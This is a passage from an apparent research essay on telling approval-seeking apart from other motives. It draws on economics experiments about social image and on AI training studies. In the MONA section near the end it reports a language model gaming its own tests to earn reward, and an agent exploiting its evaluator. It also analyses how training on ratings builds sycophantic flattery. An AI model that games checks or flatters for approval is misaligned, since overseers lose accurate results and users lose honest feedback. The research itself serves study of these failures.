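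In Hashidate's model, every menu has a reference point with one value for the agent's payoff and one for other people's, each between the best and worst on the menu. The reference point can alter how much weight the agent gives to each side's payoff. Suppose a person can keep everything, which is worth 1 to them and 0 to the recipient, or compromise, which is worth 0.6 to them and 0.5 to the recipient. With a weight of 1 on both payoffs, the compromise is worth 1.1, so the person chooses it. Now add the option of giving everything away, worth 0 to the person and 1 to the recipient. The compromise may look less generous beside it, so suppose the weight on the recipient's payoff falls to 0.5. The compromise is then worth 0.85 and giving everything away 0.5, so the person keeps everything, which is still worth 1. Adding an option they didn't choose has reversed their choice between the other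 two, which violates WARP.

The model still rules out many patterns of choice. Its reference point depends only on the extremes of the menu, so adding a division with in-between payoffs changes neither the reference point nor the weights. If such an addition made the person switch from the compromise to keeping everything, the model would be wrong, whereas an analyst free to redescribe the options could have accommodated the switch.

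Saruya and Yagasaki (2025), in *Norms and Emotions*, let the reference point come from what the person thinks others do. Let n be the option that the person believes people usually choose from menu A, and w(x) how admirable they believe option x to be. Their utility from choosing x is:

U(x; A) = u(x) − max{w(n) − w(x), 0} + β·max{w(x) − w(n), 0}

Here u is the person's private utility. The first max term represents shame at falling short of the usual choice, and the second, multiplied by β, represents pride at exceeding it. If β is below 1, shame is the stronger motive.

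Suppose someone can give $10 to a charity collector at the door. Keeping the money has a private utility of 3 and giving it away has 0. The admiration is 4 for giving and 0 for keeping, and β is 0.5. If she thinks her neighbours give nothing, keeping the money is worth 3 and giving is worth 2, so she keeps it. If she thinks they give $10, keeping the money is worth −1 and giving is worth 0, so she gives. But not answering the door would have been worth 3. Her private preference for a menu without the donation reveals the shame, even though she donates at the door.

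Pride produces a different pattern of choices. If the admiration for giving rises to 8 and her neighbours again give nothing, she now gives, because giving is worth 4 and keeping is worth 3. If she couldn't refuse, she would have nothing to be proud of and giving would be worth 0. She therefore gives whether or not she can refuse, but strictly prefers to have the option of refusing. An ordinary utility function over amounts of money would make her indifferent to an option she never uses. In either case, Saruya and Yagasaki infer her beliefs about her neighbours from her choices and don't require those beliefs to be accurate.

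Someone could try this on the reviewer by letting it choose in private which drafts it will have available, before a user watches it send one. A kind reviewer has no reason to discard the flattering draft. If it discards that draft in private but sends it whenever it is available, some pressure at the second stage must be making it act against its private ranking. This could be concern for the user's opinion or something closer to temptation. The test also requires the agent to believe that the first stage is private. In a 2018 working paper, Hashidate acknowledges that if nobody observes the menu choice, the analyst can't observe it either, and suggests collecting anonymous responses. That anonymity is hard to offer a model that suspects its developers read everything it writes.

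Status raises a similar problem, because people often enjoy the goods that raise their standing. *Preferences over consumption and status* (2013) gives axioms under which an analyst can use a person's choices to separate the personal value of consumption from its social value, without assuming how the two combine. The separation is unique only if the analyst has observed the person's choices within different subgroups of other people. No number of purchases made in front of the same neighbours is enough, because the analyst also needs to see what the person buys when only some of those neighbours are there to compare with.

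### Consistency in language models

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, budget tasks involving risk, delay, food and sharing with others. Andrews reports that its average CCEI exceeded 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, though Andrews accepts that they were powerful enough for their purpose. He also cites Wen (2025), where assigning models a role, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. It makes sense to test consistency within one role, because an economist and a biotechnologist may want different things.

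In more recent tests, consistency has depended on the axiom tested. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Each model answered with a single label, such as A or B, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster defined a preference for A as a higher probability of choosing A. They read the underlying scores directly for seven models and relied mainly on repeated answers for the other five.

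Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one with a lower return and higher risk. Rankings of three portfolios rarely formed cycles. The share of consistent triples ranged from 0.857 to 1 in the results table, with Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest, although the paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957. The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical except for their labels. Scores on this test ranged from 0 to 0.836, where 1 means the model chose both labels with equal probability and 0 means it always chose the same one. Buchanan and Foster averaged out this position effect in their other tests by presenting each menu in both orders.

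They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, which should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. For a single comparison, a score of 0.920 corresponds to a shift of about 0.16 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 54 to 46. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7, which would turn an even split into 94 to 6 and is larger than the increase in the log-odds of flattery from the user's plea in the first section.

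Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't. This makes an approval weight hard to measure, because the estimate depends on strength. A researcher who introduces an audience and rearranges the menu at the same time could easily mistake an effect of layout for an effect of approval. An analyst free to adjust the approval term could even explain the third portfolio's influence by a shifting reference point, as in Hashidate's model. But swapping the labels on two identical portfolios can't change what anyone would think of the choice, so an approval term fixed in advance can't explain the position effect.

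Even a model with a stable ranking may not act on it elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting different policies. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each of four domains. The functions predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. By the standards of this section, the models had coherent preferences.

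Zhou and Ackerman then offered the models those same outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary contest in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the prizes. Across 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties, the entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A wider gap in utility between the two prizes made no detectable difference.

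The models could write better when told to. Entries written under a prompt that stressed the importance of the contest and told the model to perform well won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without that instruction. Prizes that funded something harmful lowered quality, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which no prize was mentioned. So the judges could detect differences in quality, and text about prizes could affect how well the models wrote. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't produce an incentive effect either.

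One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe only how a model answers questions about outcomes. Another is that the models have these preferences but don't believe that writing an essay in a chat window will save anyone's life. The effect of harmful prizes is some evidence against the second explanation, but a model could react to harmful wording without believing the sponsor's offer. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that preferences might guide behaviour in other settings. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but found mixed or null results for task performance.

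A model might reliably choose "the user thanks you" over "the user is disappointed" in a list of paired outcomes, and a utility function with a large approval term might predict those choices almost perfectly. The model could still write the same review whether or not the review could earn it thanks. Evidence that approval influences the reviews has to come from the reviews themselves, or from behaviour very close to them.

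The reviewer that passed the budget test may praise merits to be liked, to be kind or to be complete. All three motives can produce the same utility function over problems and merits, and GARP applies only to those quantities. Passing the test is therefore consistent with an approval term in the objective, but is not evidence for one.

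## Separating approval from other motives in people's choices

Changing the conditions under which the business-plan reviewer writes might show whether it is kind or wants to be liked, even though collecting more reviews under the same conditions won't. Suppose users still receive every review but can no longer find out who wrote it. A gentle review comforts them as much as before, but flattery can no longer win the reviewer their good opinion. If the reviewer flatters less when anonymous, and anonymity changed nothing else it cares about, then some of its earlier flattery was meant to win approval.

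Hiding the review itself would be a worse test, because a reviewer who flatters to comfort the reader would lose the reason to flatter, just as one who seeks approval would.

### Changing approval and nothing else

Economists use the term "exclusion assumption" for the condition that nothing else changes. In Bursztyn and Jensen's formula, a researcher can change any part of the image term, as long as the change is unrelated to the action's ordinary benefits and drawbacks. In principle, the researcher could change how much people care about a group's opinion or what the group admires. Both are hard to change at will, so most researchers change what the group can see.

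Bursztyn and Jensen separated approval from other motives in two Los Angeles high schools where almost all the students were Hispanic. They offered students a free online course for the SAT, a college entrance exam, and varied whether students expected their classmates to learn who had signed up. In ordinary classes, fewer students signed up when the decision was public, while in honours classes publicity made no difference. Among students who took both kinds of class, publicity reduced sign-ups when the offer came in an ordinary class and increased them when it came in an honours class. A general dislike of being observed can't explain this result, because the effect changed direction with the audience. Students who said that popularity mattered to them responded most to publicity.

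Making a choice private can change more than the approval it brings. People who can see each other's decisions may learn that a course is good, or look forward to taking it with friends. When the United States replaced paper food stamps with electronic cards, claiming became more private but also quicker, so a rise in claims could have either cause. Such a test can still be useful if the other change works in the opposite direction to privacy. Bursztyn and Jensen describe a study by Funk of postal voting in Switzerland, which made voting easier and should have raised turnout. In small communities turnout fell substantially, which suggests that some people there had been going to the polls to be seen.

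### Blaming chance

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Many dictators give away exactly half, which is hard to explain by a taste for fairness alone. If unfairness becomes unpleasant gradually, keeping one cent more than half is hardly less fair but makes the dictator a cent richer. Dictators who care only about money and fairness should therefore keep slightly more than half.

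In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) add a wish to look fair to the dictator's motives, using an image term like Bénabou and Tirole's. This makes giving slightly less than half less attractive, because it makes the dictator look less fair than everyone who gave half.

To test this, they paired students and had one in each pair, the dictator, divide $20 between the two. Depending on the round, there was a 0, 25%, 50% or 75% probability that chance would decide the split instead. Chance gave the recipient either $0 or $20 in one version, and either $1 or $19 in another. Everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how each pair's money was finally divided, but not whether chance had decided. Dictators chose only after learning that their choice would count. They therefore had the same $20 to divide whatever the odds, and the odds affected only what other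 people could conclude from a selfish split.

When chance could not intervene in the $1 version, 69% of dictators gave half, 17% gave nothing and 3% gave $1. When chance intervened three times out of four, 34% gave half, 10% gave nothing and 48% gave $1. A generous person has no reason to give exactly $1, and a selfish person would rather give nothing, so dictators probably chose $1 because chance could have produced that amount. In the $0 version, the dictators who stopped giving half moved towards $0, and nobody gave $1 at any of the four probabilities.

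Andreoni and Bernheim made chance equally likely to favour either side because students in a pilot had tried to compensate recipients for unfavourable odds. One student in the main experiment still alternated between giving $1 and $19 so that both partners would have equal opportunities.

The experiment rules out fairness as the only motive, but it doesn't show why people want to look fair. The students came from economics courses at the same university and might have met again, so they could have cared about the audience's reaction itself or about later dealings with the audience. Andreoni and Bernheim write that they didn't need to separate these two concerns for their purposes.

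### Paying to leave unseen

Anonymity removes most of the worry about later dealings. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) asked 40 dictators to each divide $10 with an anonymous receiver. After the dictators had decided, but before the receivers heard about the game, each dictator could take $9 and leave. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn about the game.

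Leaving makes no sense for someone who cares only about how much money each person gets, because a selfish dictator could keep $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left, and nine of those 11 had planned to give something.

Dictators might have left because they disliked being responsible for the receiver, because they wanted to avoid making the decision, or because the offer seemed like a hint from the experimenter. Dana and colleagues therefore ran a private version, in which receivers got any money with a note calling it an additional payment and never learned that someone had chosen to give it. The dictators were still responsible for the receiver, still had a decision to make and got the same $9 offer to leave. Only 1 of 24 took it, compared with 9 of 21 in a repeat of the original game.

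In the private version, 13 of the 24 dictators still gave something. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the repeat of the original version, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

Dana and colleagues suggest a utility function for the dictators who left:

U = 10 − m − α·|e − m|

Here m is the gift, e is what the dictator thinks the receiver expects, and α is the utility the dictator loses for each dollar of difference between them. If the receiver expects $5, keeping everything is worth 10 − 5α. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. A dictator with an α between 0.2 and 1 would give nothing if they had to play, but would rather leave. With an α above 1, they would give $5 if they had to play, which makes leaving even more attractive.

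So this function predicts that anyone who gives because of the receiver's expectations will pay $1 to leave if they can. Across both studies, 17 of the 43 people who had planned to give in the ordinary game left. The other 26 still gave, so they must have cared about something the function omits, perhaps the receiver's welfare or the experimenter's opinion.

Hiding the source of a gift doesn't always have a large effect. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) compared a standard game with one whose recipients didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Andreoni and Bernheim, this work indicates that what recipients might infer matters little when the recipients are far enough removed from the dictator. However, the standard game was already double blind, meaning that the experimenters couldn't link choices to people either, so dictators may already have had little concern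 for their image.

### Putting a price on the pressure to give

The dictators who left showed that avoiding the receiver's judgement was worth at least $1 to them, but not how much more. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. The fundraisers collected for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit. Some of these flyers also had a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed.

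People who enjoy giving would use the warning to be at home, or would send money if they couldn't be. People who give only because refusing is hard would avoid the door. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%.

The plain flyer had no effect on how many households gave, perhaps because it attracted about as many willing donors as it deterred reluctant ones. But the flyer with the box reduced the share of households giving to the hospital by 28%, from a base of 7%, and the share giving to the other charity by 40%, from a base of 5%. Almost all of the fall came from donations of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online.

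To express the pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues wrote down a utility function. Leaving out gifts by post and changing some letters to avoid clashes, it is:

U = u(W − g) + a·b(g) − S·max(T − g, 0)

*W* is the person's wealth and *g* is the gift. The first term is the utility of the money they keep. The second is the utility they get from helping the charity, where the parameter *a* measures how altruistic they are towards it. *T* is a gift large enough to end the pressure, and *S* is the utility they lose for each dollar by which the gift falls short of *T*. Someone who doesn't open the door avoids this loss.

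DellaVigna and colleagues also needed to know how readily people change their plans for money, since this determines how many dollars a given amount of avoidance is worth. They offered another 11,900 households a survey lasting 5 or 10 minutes for $0, $5 or $10, again with and without flyers. Without these surveys, their estimate of how people respond to money would have rested only on the model's assumed formulas. They then chose the parameter values that brought the predicted rates of answering, giving, completing surveys and opting out as close as possible to the observed rates.

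They estimated that refusing in person cost people about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the other charity, although the second figure was only marginally significant. About three-quarters of the people they approached felt no altruism towards either charity, and half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit.

Altruism and pressure can together lead someone to give when neither would be enough alone. For illustration, suppose T is $10, so that the discomfort of refusing, valued at $3.80, comes to 38 cents per dollar not given. Someone who doesn't care about the hospital at all would still refuse, because giving a dollar saves them only 38 cents of discomfort. Someone who values each dollar to the hospital at 70 cents would give under pressure, because 70 and 38 cents add up to more than a dollar, but wouldn't give otherwise. It makes little sense to ask which motive caused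 this person's gift, since both were needed.

DellaVigna and colleagues consider other explanations for the results. If people had taken the flyer as a sign of a poor charity, large donations should have fallen too. If they had liked the cause but not the conversation, more of them should have sent money. It is less clear that the $3.80 measures concern for the solicitor's opinion. In the group whose flyers had a box, 12% of households ticked it, which the solicitor and possibly the neighbours could see. If people minded only what a refusal revealed about them, ticking the box should have been nearly as unpleasant as saying no. The $3.80 may therefore include the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face.

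### Being rich and looking rich

People may want a prestigious credit card for its services or because it impresses others. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2018) separated these reasons by working with an Indonesian bank that marketed platinum cards to high-income customers. They offered both the platinum card and a nondescript product with identical benefits. Customers wanted the platinum card more, and were more likely to use it in restaurants and bars, where others could see it, but not online. Like visible generosity, a visible card might still bring material rewards, such as better service from a waiter.

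In a final experiment, raising people's self-esteem reduced their demand for status goods, though the published version describes this evidence as suggestive. Part of the card's appeal may therefore be how it makes its owners feel about themselves, even when no one else sees it.

Self-image and social image are hard to separate in earlier choice experiments on status, such as Solnick and Hemenway's in 1998. Participants choose between imaginary societies, for example one where they earn more and one where they earn less but are better off than their neighbours. Choosing the second could mean that they want to be richer than others or that they want others to know it. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) add the income that other people think the participant has. They use the softmax rule with the utility:

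U = α₁·log(own income) + α₂·log(average income) + α₃·log(perceived income)

In their preferred experiment, the estimates were 0.590 for own income, −0.097 for average income and 0.153 for perceived income. The ratio of the last estimate to the first means people would give up about 0.26% of their income to look 1% richer.

Bottan and colleagues estimate the weight on self-image by assuming that people compare both their real and their perceived income with the average, so that a rise in average income worsens both comparisons. If only social image mattered, the coefficient on average income would be −0.153. The estimated coefficient is −0.097, which is closer to zero, so the implied weight on self-image is slightly negative (−0.055) and not statistically different from zero. At the upper end of the 90% confidence interval, self-image is 19.3% as important as social image.

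This bound also depends on an exclusion assumption. The instructions said that prices, occupations and working hours would be the same in both societies. But a richer society may have better public services, and Bottan and colleagues think some participants took this into account. If better services added 0.1 to the coefficient on average income, the true weight on self-image would be 0.045, which is 29% of the weight on social image and well above the bound.

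In the preferred experiment, participants earned a bonus for predicting which option most other people would choose, on the theory that their predictions would reflect their own preferences without their having to admit to them. When Bottan and colleagues asked a different group what they would choose themselves, the coefficient on perceived income was −0.145, as if people wanted to look poorer. This was probably because wanting to look rich seems vain, and people didn't want to admit to it. If so, their concern for looking good to the researchers was strong enough to reverse the sign of the weight the experiment was meant to measure. Rewarding predictions may reduce this bias, but participants may then be wrong about what others want or see themselves as exceptions.

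In other settings, self-image can matter a great deal. Bursztyn and Jensen describe an experiment with young men in Pakistan, about a quarter of whom gave up a fifth of a day's wage rather than anonymously tick a box expressing gratitude to the US government. Fewer men refused when they expected others to see their decision, since most of the people around them did not share the refusers' hostility. The researchers varied the payment and whether others would see the decision, and estimated that social pressure was worth about two-fifths of a day's wage.

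### From two flattery rates to an approval weight

The reviewer's approval weight can also be estimated from a contrast between public and private choices. Suppose it flatters 20% of the time when users receive its reviews unsigned, and 60% of the time when it signs them. Visibility v is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. As before, flattery lowers accuracy by 0.6 and raises approval by 0.7, so:

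log-odds of flattery = μ·(−0.6 + 0.7·λ·v)

The unsigned reviews determine the choice sensitivity μ. A rate of 20% has log-odds of −1.386, so μ is 1.386/0.6, or about 2.31. The signed reviews then determine λ. A rate of 60% has log-odds of 0.405, and dividing by μ gives 0.176. Adding 0.6 gives 0.7λ = 0.776, so λ is about 1.11. On these scales, approval counts slightly more than accuracy.

With 100 independent reviews of each kind, a 95% confidence interval for λ would run from about 0.85 to 1.37. More reviews would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct errors in the assumptions, some of which matter a lot.

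The calculation assumes that accuracy is the reviewer's only reason to prefer one review over the other when both are unsigned. If the reviewer is also kind, and kindness adds 0.3 to the utility of flattery whether or not the review is signed, the net disadvantage of unsigned flattery falls from 0.6 to 0.3. To explain the same 20%, μ must then be 4.62, and λ falls to 0.55. The product of μ and λ is 2.56 in both cases, because it depends only on the change in log-odds and the difference in approval. The two flattery rates are therefore better evidence that an audience matters to the reviewer than of how much it matters compared with accuracy.

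More unsigned reviews could settle this if the plans were less bad, so that flattery lowered accuracy by only 0.3. The reviewer should then flatter 33% of the time if kindness plays no part, and half the time if it does, because the effects of kindness and accuracy would cancel.

The estimate also depends on the values for approval and visibility. If signing raises the approval that flattery earns by only half as much as the users' ratings suggested, the true λ is 2.22. It is also 2.22 if the reviewer believes that only half the users notice the signature.

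Finally, the calculation uses the same μ for signed and unsigned reviews. A reviewer might take more care when its name is on the review, which would raise μ. But greater care only makes the reviewer more likely to choose the review it already prefers, so a higher μ alone could not raise the rate of flattery from 20% to above 50%.

### When being seen changes something else

Visibility often brings material rewards later. Suppose users tip flattering reviewers whose identity they know, and the tip is worth 0.4 to the reviewer. The two flattery rates identify only the sum of the tip's value and 0.7λ. That sum is 0.776, so λ would be 0.54 instead of the 1.11 estimated without tips. A researcher could test whether tips explain the flattery by adding signed reviews for users who can't tip or come back. If the reviewer still flatters these users 60% of the time, the tips were not the reason.

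Studies of how people behave with strangers come close to this check. In experiments with door-to-door visitors, people are unlikely to meet the visitor again, so Bursztyn and Jensen argue that later gains can't fully explain concern for image. But they caution that family or friends may be listening, that people may not believe their answers are confidential, or that people may simply behave as they would with someone they know.

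A choice hidden from other participants may still be visible to the researcher. If people try equally hard to please the researcher in public and in private, comparing the two conditions removes most of the effect. But participants may notice that the researcher is changing the audience and act as they think the study requires. Andreoni and Bernheim designed their procedures so that nobody could connect a dictator with their strategy. They regard any remaining pressure to please as similar to that in ordinary social life, and so as part of what they were studying. That is reasonable for a study of whether people want to look good, but it doesn't show whose approval people want.

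Comparing people who are seen with people who are not can also mislead if they choose whether to be seen. For example, half of all reviewers might flatter 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whether or not anyone knows who they are. If the first half all sign their reviews and the second half do not, signed reviews will be flattering 60% of the time and unsigned ones 20%. The calculation above would again give a λ of 1.11, although none of these reviewers cares about approval. Researchers avoid this problem by deciding at random who will be seen.

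Even then, the people who most dislike being judged may leave before they make a choice, as in the dictator game with the $9 exit. An analysis of only the dictators who stayed would miss much of the concern for image. So would a study of only the households that opened their doors, which is why DellaVigna and colleagues treat avoidance as part of the evidence.

### When individuals and groups influence each other

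Without an experiment, researchers often have only records of how groups behave. Reviewers on platforms where flattery is common may flatter more than reviewers elsewhere, but this does not establish that they are conforming, because each reviewer also influences the group. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because it resembles watching a person and their reflection move together without knowing which causes the other's movement.

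A simple model shows why more data of the same kind won't help. Let a reviewer's rate of flattery be:

f = c + β·F + δ·n + γ·N

F is the average rate on the platform, n is 1 if the reviewer is new and 0 otherwise, and N is the share of the platform's reviewers who are new. The constant c is the same everywhere. β measures conformity to what colleagues do, and γ measures the effect of having new colleagues regardless of what they do. Averaging over everyone on a large platform and solving for F gives:

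F = [c + (δ + γ)·N] / (1 − β)

Suppose that new reviewers flatter 20 percentage points more than experienced ones on the same platform, so δ is 0.2. Suppose also that the rate of flattery is 40 points higher on a platform with only new reviewers than on one with none, so (δ + γ)/(1 − β) is 0.4. Two possible solutions are β = 0.5 with γ = 0, which means strong conformity, and β = 0 with γ = 0.2, which means no conformity. Both fit every reviewer on every platform equally well.

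Conformity amplifies the effect of a change in training. If training made each reviewer 10 points less inclined to flatter, average flattery would fall by 10 points without conformity. It would fall by 20 with a β of 0.5, because each reviewer would also shift by half the change in the average. Reviewers on the same platform can also behave alike because of a shared cause that the model leaves out, such as users who all enjoy praise.

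Researchers can avoid this circularity by changing what one person knows or does and observing someone else. Bursztyn and Jensen describe an experiment with pairs of clients at a Brazilian brokerage. The first client decided whether to try to buy a new asset, and the experimenters varied whether the second heard about this before deciding, so only the first could influence the second. Second clients were more likely to want the asset if they heard that the first had chosen it, perhaps because they took the choice as a sign of a good investment. But a lottery determined whether the first client got the asset, and the effect was larger when the first client did. The lottery result gave no further information about the investment's quality, so the difference suggests that people also wanted to keep up with their peer.

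Knowing who can see whom can also help separate approval from other motives. In a supermarket study by Mas and Moretti, cashiers worked faster when a more productive colleague joined their shift, but only if that colleague could see them. If the colleague had just set an example or made the whole shift run better, cashiers the colleague couldn't see should have sped up too. The effect was also larger for cashiers who interacted more with the colleague. This fits a wish for the colleague's good opinion, although a colleague they interacted with more might also be more likely to complain to a manager.

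## How approval gets into a learned agent's objective, by design or through training

Mas and Moretti's cashiers worked faster in front of a productive colleague without anyone programming them to. With an AI agent, a developer can deliberately add a reward for a good reputation, or accidentally produce an approval-seeking agent by using people's approval as the score in training. In both cases, the developer controls only the reward, and the agent may learn a different objective.

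### Paying agents for a good reputation

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, trained agents to play Clean Up, a game in which five players share a small two-dimensional world with an orchard and a river. Players earn one point for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and the other four can also collect the extra apples that grow as a result. Most learning agents rewarded only for their own points never learn to cooperate in this game.

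McKee and colleagues therefore added a reputation term to the reward:

r = r_game − α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

Here r_game is the reward from the game itself, which comes mostly from apples, c is how much pollution the agent has cleaned, and c̄ is the group's average. Each agent had an α between 2.4 and 3.0 and a β between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind the average reduced an agent's reward roughly fifteen times as much as getting ahead of it. Unlike the people in Saruya and Yagasaki's model, these agents lost a little reward for doing more than others, which McKee and colleagues interpret as an aversion to being exploited.

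The reputation term is zero whenever all agents clean the same amount, even if that amount is zero, so it doesn't directly reward cleaning. But suppose one agent, trying actions at random, cleans 5 units while the other four clean none, making the average 1. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, the cleaner loses 0.72 for being 4 units above the average, and each of the others loses 2.7 for being 1 unit below it, which gives them a reason to start cleaning.

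Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the term's role similarly in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later paper on the same experiment. By the end of training, the reputation term was always small compared with the reward from apples. They think it worked by helping the group discover that cleaning leads to more reward. An analyst who only added up the trained agents' rewards could easily conclude that reputation was unimportant, even if it had shaped what the agents learned.

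McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in an identifiable condition, where each player had its own colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. They trained another 120 in an anonymous condition, where the other players looked alike and the information about their cleaning was corrupted. They also had 120 people, in groups of five, play seven rounds in each condition. Groups of agents and groups of people both cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable.

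For the agents, this result was largely built in, since the reputation term can't do much without reliable information about who cleaned. Identifiable agents also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, which is more informative because nothing in the reward specified turn-taking. People took turns too, and the groups that did so most earned the most.

Each person played in both conditions, but the researchers tested each agent only in the condition it had trained in, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent trained under observation does once it becomes anonymous. Hughes and colleagues argue that a concern for reputation can explain the effect of anonymity, which rival models, such as agents that dislike unequal rewards, probably can't. They don't claim that this concern is what made people cooperate.

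The reward is also calculated from measured cleaning, with no audience judging the agent. Hughes and colleagues assume everybody already knows that the group values cleaning. In the terms used earlier, each action earns a fixed amount of approval given what the rest of the group does, whatever the other players believe about the agent's motives.

### Learning what others punish

Agents can also learn what their group disapproves of. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents can punish each other by firing a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. All the agents learn from a public record of who hit whom and who could have hit someone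 but didn't, with holding back treated as approval.

From this record, each agent trains a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The agent then receives an extra reward:

- +α if it punishes and the classifier puts the probability of punishment at 0.5 or more
- −β if it punishes and the classifier puts the probability below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't punish

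The extra reward is thus for disapproving of the same things as everyone else, not for being approved of. Agents learn to comply with norms instrumentally, because they lose time and points when they are hit.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games. In one, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. The second game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning one kind. In both games, agents with the classifier and the extra reward coordinated better and earned more than agents without them, even after subtracting the reward they lost when punished. They punished about as often in the berry game and more often in the other, so the gains must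 have come from better-directed punishment.

Some groups settled on planting blue berries even though no member preferred them. If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish those who don't, their classifiers learn that pattern and the extra reward reinforces it. A business-plan reviewer that learned norms this way on a platform full of flatterers might learn to punish honest colleagues.

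### Rewarding what an overseer approves of

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over, rather than pursuing an outcome of its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) cite this proposal as a forerunner of the training method MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

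Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. At step i, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of:

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This can teach an agent to use its early steps to spoil the evaluation of its later ones. MONA sets γ to zero, so that no later reward affects the training of the current step, and has the agent maximise:

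I(i) + A(i)

I(i) is the immediate reward. A(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. Training therefore encourages the agent to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose the business-plan reviewer asks the user one question before writing, either how much the company loses on each customer or what the user loves most about the plan. An overseer who knows what a good review requires scores the question about losses 0.8 and the other 0.5. But the question about losses puts the user in a bad mood, and the review that follows earns only 0.4, compared with 0.9 after the pleasant question. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards and favours the pleasant question, by 1.4 to 1.2. MONA counts only the score for the question itself,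 so it favours the question about losses, by 0.8 to 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that solved programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote test cases, which another model scored only for validity and correctness. It then wrote a program, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests, although both methods used the same scores.

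The approval has to come from judging the plan itself. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by having a fixed copy of the model complete the task and checking the result. The agent learned to exploit that copy, even though training still optimised each step only for its immediate reward.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because flattery takes only one step. The reviewer may have asked the right question, but it will still learn to write a flattering review if that review earns the higher immediate score. The agent also keeps an incentive to convince its overseer that an action will turn out well. And it may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

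### When approval is the training signal

In most training on human ratings, developers want good answers and use approval as a stand-in. The training algorithm then works much like the one McKee and colleagues used for their game players. For a task with a single step, leaving out refinements, that rule is:

change in parameters = δ·R·∇log P(a)

R is the reward for action a, δ is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and ∇log P(a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A higher reward moves the parameters further in that direction.

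Suppose the reviewer's only parameter is its log-odds of flattery, and its reward is the user's approval, 0.9 for flattery and 0.2 for honesty. If it flatters with probability p and training uses step size δ, the log-odds change by an average of δ·p·(1 − p)·(0.9 − 0.2) per review. This is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so training keeps increasing the rate of flattery. The calculation doesn't depend on why the reviewer flatters.

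A real model has billions of parameters, and which of them change in training may depend on why the model wrote what it did. Suppose a process inside the reviewer estimates what this user would like to hear and steers the review towards it. When the review earns a high rating, the update tends to strengthen whatever made that review more likely, including this process. If the next user likes bluntness, the same process produces a blunt review, and a high rating tends to strengthen the process again.

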